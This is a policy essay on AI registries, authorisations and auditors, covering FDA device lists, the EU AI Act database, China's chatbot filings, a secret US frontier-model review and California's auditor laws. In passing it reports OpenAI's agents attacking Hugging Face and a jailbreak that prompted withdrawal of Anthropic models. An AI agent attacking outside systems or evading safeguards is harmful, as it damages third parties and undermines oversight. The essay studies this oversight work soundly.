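A later study, *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024), looked beyond the FDA's summaries and found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 authorised devices, or 43 percent. Only 22 of the 521 had been through a randomised trial. Manufacturers may have given the FDA confidential data that the researchers never saw, so the 43 percent figure reflects only the evidence that doctors and buyers can check.

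Recalls offer some evidence about what happens to devices after authorisation. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in JAMA Health Forum, followed 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6 percent, had a total of 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they mainly affected devices without reported clinical validation.

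This suggests that more testing before sale would have caught some faults, but companies that skip clinical studies may also differ in how they write and maintain software. A recall also doesn't necessarily mean that a patient was harmed, as the remedy may be a software update. Publicly traded companies made about half the devices but accounted for more than 90 percent of the recalls. The researchers suspect that investors push these companies to launch early, but their products may instead have more users to notice faults.

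### Whether the American list changes anything by itself

All these studies are about authorisation. If the FDA took down its web page, every device on it would remain legal to sell, and new devices would face the same review. The list therefore seems unlikely to make manufacturers test more thoroughly, unless buyers or researchers use it in a way that hurts careless manufacturers.

Researchers use the list to find AI devices to study, which they would otherwise have had to pick out of a much larger database of medical devices. Their findings on missing data have become part of the argument for stricter rules. This is a benefit of publication, but it affects manufacturers slowly, through politics.

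There is less sign of an effect on hospitals. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues (2023) looked for AI-specific billing codes and found claims for only 16 procedures. Most were for assessing blocked heart arteries or detecting diabetic eye disease. Hospitals also use AI that they don't bill for separately, so real use is wider. Even so, many listed devices had apparently found few paying users, and whether insurers would pay seems to have mattered much more than being on the list.

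The first edition of the FDA's list could allow a better test of whether hospitals rely on it, because many of its 343 devices had already been on the market for years when it was published in September 2021. If hospitals do rely on the list, sales of those devices should then have risen compared with sales of similar devices that the FDA had overlooked. No study seems to have tried this, perhaps because manufacturers rarely publish sales by device.

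Buyers can't conclude much from a device's absence from the FDA's list, because the agency finds devices partly by searching for AI-related terms in their public documents, and manufacturers don't describe their products consistently. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Enabled Software in and as Medical Devices* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the marketing of 119 devices with their clearance documents. The two conflicted in 15 cases, for example because a company advertised AI that the documents did not mention.

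Companies can also try to stay outside the FDA's authority. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises doctors, if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. General wellness products can avoid review too. In July 2025 the FDA warned Whoop, which makes a fitness band, that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device, but Whoop maintained that it was a wellness feature. The FDA's January 2026 guidance then made it easier for wearables of this kind to qualify as wellness products. As with New York's hiring software, how a company describes its product can decide whether the rules apply.

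The American system deals with updates more carefully than China's public list does. Since 2022 a manufacturer has been able to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, a company might be allowed to retrain its software on scans from new hospitals if accuracy stays above an agreed level. The FDA therefore sets limits on future versions in advance, but it still relies on the manufacturer to run the tests honestly.

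### The European database

The European Union's database will cover many more uses of AI than the FDA's list, with much less official checking of each system. Article 6 of the AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, or if it serves a purpose listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, exam marking, credit scoring or border control. The database is for systems with a purpose listed in the annex.

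Article 49 requires the provider to register itself and the system before putting it on the market. Under Article 71, the European Commission runs the database and must make most of it public and easy to search. An entry describes the system's purpose and the data it uses, outlines how it works, and includes instructions for use. It also states whether the system is on the market, in which countries, and whether an outside body has issued a certificate.

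For most uses in the annex, no outside body will have checked the system's compliance. The provider checks it, signs a declaration and registers. A hiring tool could therefore appear in an official EU database before any official has looked at it. A reader's main assurance is that a false declaration would break the law.

The public will not see entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, where the state has the most power over people. These go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. There are reasonable arguments for some secrecy, since criminals could learn how to avoid a detection tool. But the critics who accused Amsterdam and Helsinki of listing mainly uncontroversial tools could make a similar complaint here, where the law requires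 the omission.

The database will also be of limited use to individuals. Public authorities must register when they use a high-risk system from the annex, but private companies need not. A job applicant could find out that a hiring tool exists and what it does, but not which companies use it.

### Systems that declare themselves exempt

Article 6 makes an exception for a system whose purpose is in the annex if the provider decides that it poses no significant risk because it only does something minor. It might perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has finished, check past decisions for unusual patterns, or prepare material for a person to assess. A program that puts CVs into a standard format would probably qualify, but one that ranks the candidates would not, because a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

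The provider makes this judgement itself. In the original Act, it also had to write down its reasons, keep them for the authorities and register the system as exempt, with an entry stating which of the conditions applied and briefly why. Under Article 80, a national authority that suspects a wrong classification can evaluate the system and order the provider to comply. The authority can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the rules. The Act directs authorities to take the database into account when choosing what to check.

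Requiring an entry for exempt systems can deter false claims by making them easier to detect. Suppose full compliance costs a provider €200,000, and being caught wrongly claiming the exemption would cost it €2 million in fines and corrections. A provider that cares only about money will comply if it expects the chance of discovery to be above 10 percent. An authority with a searchable list of exempt systems can look through all the hiring tools in an afternoon and pick out the implausible explanations. Without the list, it has to wait for a complaint or find the product by chance, and the likelihood of discovery could easily fall below 10 percent. The entry adds little to an honest provider's costs, because the provider has to write down its reasons anyway.

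The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include the exception, so every system with a listed purpose would have been high-risk. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that a provider who thought its system harmless should notify the national authority, which would have three months to object. In September 2023 more than a hundred civil society organisations urged legislators to remove the exception altogether, calling it a loophole and blaming lobbying by technology companies. The final Act kept the exception but replaced the Parliament's advance check with registration.

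In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing the registration too, as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. Providers would still have to document their reasons and show them to an authority on request. The Commission considered registration a disproportionate burden for systems that were not high-risk. Industry had been pressing for broader relief from the Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause in its main obligations, and trade associations such as DigitalEurope campaigned for simpler rules and later deadlines.

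Civil society groups, including the network European Digital Rights, opposed the deletion, as did the EU's own data protection authorities. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that the deletion would reduce accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption when they shouldn't. Even if providers act in good faith, the Commission's argument is weak because it relies on their own classification of these systems as low-risk, and the entry exists so that others can check that classification.

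The member states' governments restored the registration duty in their negotiating position in March 2026, and the final law, Regulation 2026/1744, keeps it in a simplified form. It also postpones the duties for all high-risk systems in the annex until December 2027. Industry therefore got much of the delay it wanted but failed to keep exempt systems out of the database.

It is unclear whether this was regulatory capture. The companies lobbied openly, as did their opponents, and there were respectable reasons for delay, including unfinished technical standards. The proposed deletion is more troubling because it would have saved each provider little while making a much more valuable form of avoidance harder to detect. But it failed, which would be surprising if industry had controlled the outcome.

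The database is now reportedly due only in late 2027, so nobody yet knows how providers will respond to it. The proportion of exempt entries will be an early clue. If nine in ten hiring tools are registered as performing only "preparatory" tasks, either the tools do less than their advertising suggests or many providers have claimed the exemption because it is convenient. Researchers could compare the purpose stated in each entry with what the company promises its customers, as Clark and colleagues did for medical devices.

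### What each regulator would lose without its list

The three regulators depend on their public lists to very different degrees. The FDA would lose almost nothing without its list, because it has the manufacturers' applications and would keep receiving them, but outside researchers would be affected more.

The CAC also holds far more than it publishes, and officials could keep reviewing services without a public list. But other organisations now use the filing number to enforce the rule. Pi and colleagues report that some Chinese app stores have removed apps that didn't comply and ask for a number before accepting new ones. The Beijing development zone sends its subsidy applicants to the CAC's public records for proof that their model is on file. Without those records, a false number would be harder to spot. A short public entry is enough for this purpose, because a store only has to confirm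 that the number exists and belongs to the product, but it gives customers little information about how well the product works.

European authorities would lose the most without their database. Providers of most high-risk systems will not have to apply to them before sale, so an authority may first learn that a system exists from the database. If the provider claims the exemption, the database may be the only place the authority can learn of it. Its value to the authorities will depend on whether they have staff to read the entries and question the doubtful ones. New York City had access to published audits of hiring tools and still missed most of the problems in them.

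## Cases in which listings and approvals were used as leverage

A regulator who can keep a product off the market can also ask for something in return for letting it on. China's internet regulator has that power over public chatbots, and in June 2026 the US government took two of the most advanced AI models off the market at very short notice. Officials who trade on an approval rarely announce it, though, and from outside the result looks like any other slow or unfavourable decision. Four questions help to tell the two apart:

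1. What decision was at stake?
2. Who gained from it, and what did they gain?
3. How much can anyone document, and how much do people infer?
4. What innocent explanation remains?

### Apple's wait in China

Apple needed an entry on China's filing list before it could offer Chinese customers Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for tasks like writing and image editing. The entry appeared on 15 July 2026. Apple had finished the Chinese version about a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Apple gets approval for iPhone AI in China with Alibaba, Baidu*.

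The suspicion of leverage goes back to June 2025, when the Financial Times reported that applications from Apple and its Chinese partner Alibaba had stalled at the CAC, China's internet regulator. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, who cited growing geopolitical uncertainty between China and the United States. Other outlets repeated the story, and Christoffel's *China is forcing Apple Intelligence delays as trade war leverage* presented the delay as a bargaining tactic. The Standard's *Apple and Alibaba's AI rollout in China delayed by Trump's trade war* relied on the same two people, so these reports amount to one piece of evidence. The published quotations don't mention Chinese officials demanding anything in exchange for approval. Officials might have been nervous about approving a famous American product while relations were bad, which would be a political reason for the delay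 but not an attempt to extract concessions.

The dates do little to show whether the approval was used as leverage. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, went to Beijing with President Trump's business delegation in May 2026, and the approval came two months later, but nobody has published anything that connects the two. Apple may also have caused some of the early delay, since it was apparently still finishing the Chinese version when the Financial Times story appeared. *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, attributes the delay to the work of adapting the features to Chinese rules.

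Another innocent explanation is that the CAC had not yet decided how to handle phones. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that July's list was the first on which the CAC cleared AI services designed for smartphones. The list included Samsung and five Chinese makers as well as Apple. But the Chinese makers already had AI features in their phones, which The Business Times reports gave them a head start, so they gained from Apple's wait even though their own entries appeared on the same day.

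The filing number for Apple Intelligence, given in China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) as "Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057", seems to contain the date 16 June 2025. If Apple applied that day, the CAC took almost 13 months to register the service, which Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China* dates to 8 July 2026. The usual wait is two to five months. However, China Daily doesn't explain the digits, and they could record some other step. Similar dates in the filing numbers of the other six phone services would suggest that all the makers had been in the same slow queue.

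There is better evidence that China used its approvals to help Chinese AI companies. In November 2024 a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign device makers would have a "simple and straightforward approval process" if they used Chinese models the CAC had already approved, and a "difficult and long" one otherwise (MacRumors, *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China*, 2024). Apple then worked with Alibaba and Baidu. On the day of the approval, Alibaba's US-listed shares rose by as much as 7.9 percent and Baidu's by as much as 4 percent.

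The CAC could have had legitimate reasons to prefer local models. Officials can review a model more easily if they already know it, and the CAC was still preparing a procedure for foreign models at the time, according to heise online's *Apple Intelligence in China*. Chinese filing is also largely meant to control what chatbots tell the public, and Alibaba's technology acts as a kind of filter in the Chinese version, so a condition that helps local companies may also serve the purpose of the filing. Reuters has since reported that Apple trained its own model for China with Alibaba's support. The CAC may have relaxed its preference for local models, or Alibaba's involvement may have satisfied it.

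In November 2026 Shanghai's regulator added tablets and laptops, and Alibaba expected the features to reach users in December, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026).

### The American review of advanced models

An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a review of advanced AI models that developers can, in principle, decline. Officials use classified tests to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Participating developers give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to such a model before release, and "trusted partners" may also get it early. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) sets out these terms. The non-profit is suing the government for the rest of the rules, so this is one side's account, although the order itself is public. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and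 Human Rights, notes that the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

A thirty-day delay is long for companies that release new models every few weeks or months, and it would halve a developer's two-month lead over its rivals. Early access is valuable to the trusted partners, who can fix weaknesses or plan products before their competitors see the model. The officials who run the review could use both the delay and early access as leverage, though there is no public evidence that they have.

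On 12 June, before the framework for these reviews existed, the Commerce Department issued Anthropic a directive under export-control law and gave it ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic suspended worldwide access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials first allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, without naming them or explaining the choice, and lifted all the controls on 30 June.

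Anthropic's competitors presumably gained some business, but it is unclear whether the government gained anything. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the directive apparently followed a warning from Amazon about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Such a warning would be a genuine security reason. Transformer still calls the decision arbitrary and says the government's poor relations with Anthropic make it hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a company that officials disliked. Amazon sells its own models, but it is also a large investor in Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to want Anthropic's models off the market.

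The weak legal basis adds to the suspicion. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes export-control law as a strained fit, partly because in May 2025 the Commerce Department had rescinded the rule that would have covered a model's weights. But officials in a hurry may use whatever law they have. The models' quick return also looks more like the end of a security scare than of a grudge, unless Anthropic made a concession that neither side has disclosed.

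Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to entities the government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that the result is licensing in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, similarly calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Whether this is right depends on what developers expect to happen if they refuse the review. Suppose a forced withdrawal would be ten times as damaging to a developer as a 30-day delay. The developer is then better off accepting the review if refusing would raise the chance of a withdrawal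 by more than 10 percentage points, and after June a developer could easily believe that it would.

No developer is publicly known to have refused a review and then had a model blocked. Anthropic's case doesn't count because there was no finished framework for it to refuse. Just Security predicted that the courts would stop any permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute. That offers some protection, but only to a developer willing to sue the government that will review its next model.

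### Results without a public list

The White House finished the framework at the start of August and decided not to publish it. An official conceded that it was not classified, but reportedly said this didn't oblige the White House to "broadcast" it. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports, citing unnamed sources quoted in the Wall Street Journal, that soon after the June order officials had also told the government's main AI testing centre to pause its public reports on models.

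Security is a good reason to keep part of such a review secret. The order classifies the benchmarks. Publishing them could show attackers which dangerous abilities the government was looking for and let developers game the tests. A published report that a model can break into a certain kind of system would also help criminals until someone fixed the system.

These reasons don't apply to everything the White House has withheld. In Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute accepts that evaluators should not reveal anything that could help a cyberattack, but he sees no such danger in publishing the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the definition refers to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities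 and national security risks but doesn't make clear what counts as state of the art.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, participants, terms and claimed legal authority, but not the classified benchmarks. It sued four agencies on 1 September, and in its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) it asked the court to make them process the request faster. The White House science office soon released 132 pages, almost all blacked out. According to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), they revealed little beyond the names of two officials involved. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework.

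A bank that wants to use one of these models cannot find out whether the government reviewed it, which version it reviewed or what it found. If the government says nothing about a model, the bank can't infer much from that, just as a missing audit was ambiguous in New York. Small developers don't know when the framework would apply to them. Security researchers don't know whether the framework tests for the behaviour that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July, even though OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts of that incident within about six weeks.

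Secrecy also makes leverage harder to rule out. If the government published each review's start and end dates and the general reasons for any delay, outsiders could check whether companies in political trouble waited longer than others. Without those records, an official who treats everyone fairly can't prove it. Londoño warns that people may suspect cronyism when a company gets approval and have similar doubts when one doesn't.

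### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The poor relations that Transformer mentioned stem in large part from a dispute over military use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This official exclusion is unrelated to any safety registry, but it relies on the same kind of power. A designation goes further than cancelling a contract because it can also keep other contractors from using the company's products in government work.

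Two courts have reached different conclusions about parallel designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

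This case is much better documented than Apple's. The government's demand and the company's refusal are on record, and a court has examined the motive for one designation. The Pentagon fairly clearly stood to gain unrestricted use of Claude, or at least a way to warn other suppliers that might ask for similar limits. Rival suppliers could gain the contracts.

The main disagreement is whether the demand was unrelated to the designation. An army has reason to worry that a supplier might change its software or switch it off during an operation. On that view, a supplier that insists on limits is exactly the kind of risk the label describes. But the Pentagon could have addressed this worry by buying from someone else. The label also penalises the company in business unrelated to the disputed uses, which looks more like punishment. The California ruling makes this the strongest evidence of leverage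 among the four cases, but the appeals ruling makes it hard to call the matter proved.

### The Cyber Trust Mark

In the fourth case, the inquiry was into the company that was going to run the list. The US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label modelled on Energy Star, covers home cameras and other connected devices, whether or not they use AI. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules for it in 2024. Each label was to carry a code that buyers could scan to see the product's security details in a public registry.

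The FCC picked UL Solutions, a large American testing company, as the programme's lead administrator. In 2025, under a new chairman, the agency opened an inquiry into the company's ties to China, and UL Solutions withdrew that December. This left the programme without a lead administrator while manufacturers were still waiting to apply.

The inquiry and the withdrawal are documented, but the link between them is an inference. A company can leave such a role because the work no longer seems worthwhile. If the inquiry did drive UL Solutions out, the FCC may still have had good reasons for it, since Chinese influence over a body that checks the security of American homes would be a real problem. UL Solutions had operated a joint venture with a Chinese state-owned inspection company for years before its appointment, so the FCC's attitude probably changed rather than the facts, as is common after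 a change of government.

Rival testing companies could hope to take over the role, and the chairman could appear tough on China. Neither possibility is evidence that anyone used the inquiry to extract something from UL Solutions. The case is a better example of how vulnerable a registry is when it depends on one administrator that officials can pressure.

### Leverage by companies

Companies can also use a listing against their rivals if they help write the criteria. The White House reviewed its AI model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios reported in *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) that selected companies saw a draft and sent back edits. The resulting framework has no process for companies to publicly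 report incidents their models cause before release, which probably suits most developers.

Companies that weren't part of the discussions are at a disadvantage, whatever the edits contained. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry concern that companies may not volunteer for a review they know so little about. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' concern that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

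The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. That helps their developers, who avoid a delay of up to 30 days, and Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them. Nvidia staff took part in the meetings, and its chief executive, a prominent supporter of open models, had met the president and the commerce secretary the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Nvidia may have influenced the exclusion, but the administration had already promoted American open models in its 2025 AI strategy and may have needed no persuading. The exclusion also has a drawback for these developers, since they can't tell customers that the government has reviewed their models.

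Officials normally consult the companies that a rule will affect, and those companies know things that officials don't. In this case, though, outsiders can't compare the draft with the final text. When industry lobbied over New York's hiring law and the EU's database, the proposals were public, so researchers and campaigners could see which words had changed and argue about who benefited. If a large developer asked for a criterion that would hurt smaller ones, the request is in a document the White House has not released.

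Sellers can misuse a listing they have no influence over by presenting it as an endorsement. For example, medical device manufacturers must register their factories with the FDA, a formality separate from getting a device authorised. Some sellers advertise their products as "FDA registered" as if the agency had approved them. American rules treat this as misbranding, and in 2021 the FDA wrote to companies that were issuing official-looking registration certificates.

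The same temptation to exaggerate exists with AI listings, as the warnings from NIST and the Chinese police suggest. A secret review makes exaggeration easier because customers can't look up what the reviewers checked. Semafor reports that officials were planning a public event to promote the framework even as they declined to publish it. Londoño asks whether a developer would still be liable for a false safety claim after the government had approved its model.

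Misleading advertising of this kind is probably much more common than official extortion, since any seller can do it and the risk is small. Nobody seems to have counted how often it happens with AI listings.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Leverage has been shown in at most one of the four official cases and is suspected in the others. Only the Pentagon case has produced a court finding that officials acted against a company for an improper reason, and another court upheld the parallel designation. In Apple's case, credible reporting describes a politically sensitive delay, but no demand is known. The June directive against Anthropic had a plausible security reason but a doubtful legal basis. In the Cyber Trust Mark case, leverage is inferred from the sequence of events.

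These cases are prominent because somebody suspected leverage, so they are not evidence that a quarter of such disputes involve it. China's lists had 2,200 filings and registrations by the end of October 2026, and hardly any have attracted this kind of attention. Journalists are much more likely to investigate a delay at Apple than one at a small company in Chengdu.

A single delay is also weak evidence of leverage. Suppose a regulator holds up 10 applications in a year to extract something from the applicants, and another 90 take just as long for ordinary reasons, such as missing documents. Only 10 percent of the long delays would then be due to leverage.

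A study of delays can just as easily undercount cases of leverage. Leverage works best when the developer gives in early, and the approval then arrives on time and looks ordinary. If 10 more developers in the example had made concessions at the first hint of trouble, the true number of cases would be 20, and the study would miss half of them. Companies that depend on the same regulator for their next product also have little reason to talk about their concessions.

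An estimate would need the dates of all applications, including refused and withdrawn ones. Researchers could then check whether American companies' waiting times in China lengthened after new tariffs while those of Korean and Chinese applicants stayed the same. But China's public list contains only approved services, and the United States has no public list of its reviews.

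## Who assesses, who pays and who can remove an entry

Both officials and the developers who pay for assessments can influence a listing by pressuring the assessor. On 9 September 2026 California became the first US state to regulate who may audit AI systems, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026). One new law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register, and the other, SB 813, lets them apply for official recognition as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Neither law creates a list of AI systems, so customers will be able to look up an assessor but not the products it has passed.

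### Compulsory registration

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. To register, auditors provide their contact details, the laws they audit against, any accreditations, the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The agency publishes this information with a registration number, which auditors must show in their advertisements. The law does not require the agency to test an auditor's skill before listing it, so an entry is largely self-declared.

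The independence rules are more demanding. An auditor may not audit its own work, or a client in which it has an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Its staff may not look for a job with the client during the audit. It may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject being audited. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as a conflict of interest.

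Legislators weakened one of these rules. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law allows it the day after. The draft also covered only audits that a state statute requires, and legislators broadened the law to include voluntary ones.

The final definition covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. A firm that tests a chatbot for dangerous advice, without reference to any statute, may therefore fall outside it. Some firms could avoid registration by selling a "safety review" instead of an audit, much as New York employers can avoid the hiring law by describing their software differently.

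Registration could also be expensive. The agency estimated that a 2025 version of the bill would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If fees covered the agency's full costs, each auditor would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year if there were 50 of them, or a tenth of that if there were 500. A large accounting firm could afford the higher fee more easily than a university team. The state could avoid this problem by charging less than the full cost.

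Governor Gavin Newsom brought the timetable forward on 18 September with State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order gives the agency until 1 December 2027 to complete key work on the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Auditors should then have about 13 months to register before it becomes mandatory. The earlier date is less secure than the one in the statute because Newsom's successor, who is about to take office, can rescind the order.

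### Voluntary recognition and its use in court

SB 813 adds a higher tier of auditor, the IVO. To become one, an auditor must satisfy the agency on matters such as its technical staff, its methods and its independence from the companies it assesses. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may charge the assessed company market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. A company unhappy with its result could still hire a different auditor the next year.

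Each IVO must report annually on its methods, any changes to its funding or governance that affect its independence, and any changes to its application. It doesn't have to report how many systems it assessed or how many failed. Buyers could not use these reports to tell a strict IVO from a lenient one, although schemes in which developers choose their certifier assume that users know the difference.

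No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The main legal reason to do so is a clause that makes an audit to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer could cite the audit in its defence, but that alone would not win the case. According to Mondaq's summary, the clause's exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

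An audit could also hurt the developer. AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to list the deficiencies the auditor found, with possible remedies where appropriate. A plaintiff could use the report to show that the developer knew about a fault and did not fix it. Developers may therefore prefer audits with a narrow scope. The report must disclose anything within that scope that the auditor did not assess, but its limitations would not have to include subjects the developer left out of the scope.

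Illinois, by contrast, requires yearly audits from 2028 but does not register the auditors, so the state has no ready list of auditors and no entry to remove when one does poor work. Virginia has opted to study IVOs, and Connecticut has opted for a pilot. A pilot could be especially useful if two IVOs assessed the same systems without seeing each other's results, because nobody yet knows how often they would agree.

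### The case for competing assessors

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, as the bill's source. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal for a model registry, developed a similar idea with Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. In both versions, elected governments choose a level of safety and license private organisations to check whether developers achieve it. The government can revoke the licence of an organisation whose clients turn out to be unsafe.

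This division of labour has advantages. A legislature can decide that a chatbot must not help a novice make a biological weapon, but it would be bad at choosing the test for this and worse at updating it every few months. Private assessors can pay for scarce experts and try different methods. If they compete, those with better or cheaper methods should gain business. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, has argued that IVOs would also separate the technical facts from the political choices.

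Policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies had government recognition too, but banks could still shop around for the top rating. An agency that refused to give it would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

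Scholl expects independent verification organizations to compete on speed and price and to check only the minimum the government requires. Some buyers may not mind, since much of the harm from an unsafe AI system would fall on other people. He also doubts that governments will punish bad assessors severely enough. Accountants for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of just $745,000, and governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left.

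The threat of removal would deter an IVO from hiding a flaw if the IVO expected to lose more money by hiding it than by reporting it. Suppose an IVO expects to earn $10 million from a client over five years, and reporting a serious flaw creates a 25 percent chance that the client leaves. Reporting the flaw would then cost the IVO $2.5 million on average. If the state would remove the IVO for hiding the flaw, ending business worth $40 million, hiding it is more profitable as long as the chance of discovery is below 6.25 percent. A state that rechecked one assessment in ten could make reporting the better choice, provided that the recheck reliably found hidden flaws and the state was willing to remove an assessor it might find hard to replace.

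Defenders of IVOs can also point out that SB 813 offers developers less protection than the proposals Scholl criticises, which would partly shield participating developers from liability. Under the bill's clause on lawsuits, an opposing lawyer can attack a lenient audit in court. Weaker protection gives developers less reason to shop around for a lenient auditor, though it also gives careful developers less reason to pay for a good audit.

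Scholl's argument about competition is harder to answer. Assigning assessors at random would stop developers from shopping for a favorable one, but he points out that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. As a compromise, the state could assign more work to assessors whose findings best matched repeat tests or later incidents, so that they competed for its approval instead of the developer's. Gujarat's auditors could earn bonuses on a similar principle, though AI tests may not yet be reliable enough for this approach.

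An earlier version of California's law would have created a commission to set a minimum compliance standard and an advanced safety standard, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law includes neither the commission nor the standards. The agency will judge IVOs on their methods, staff and conduct, but the systems they assess don't have to meet a required level of safety. An IVO could keep good records and avoid every listed conflict of interest even if its tests failed to predict harm.

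Industry will help shape the criteria, since the agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Rivals may catch one another's self-serving suggestions, but they all have an interest in tests that are cheap to pass. The law requires the agency to report the groups' findings to the legislature. If those reports also identify who proposed each criterion, outsiders will have a much better chance of spotting industry capture than with the unpublished federal framework.

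### Access as a form of payment

Assessors of advanced AI models depend on developers for fees and for access to unreleased models, internal records and large amounts of computing. The non-profit evaluator METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. METR still published a highly unflattering report, but a smaller or newer group might find it harder to criticise a company that could end its research by closing an account.

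A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. These accounts don't prove that an assessor has hidden a finding, but they suggest that rules about fees address only part of the pressure on assessors.

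The developer's own employees can be an assessor's best source. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees over their handling of sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says it is committed to working with outside assessors. One of the dismissed employees says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. AB 1405 protects whistleblowers inside auditing firms, but not people who work for the developer.

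Demand for assessors is rising fast. On 29 September, six leading technology companies signed a voluntary one-page White House accord that includes audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If several large developers need outside evaluations at once and only a handful of groups can do them, those groups should be able to insist on better terms. But the shortage would also make a government reluctant to remove any of them.

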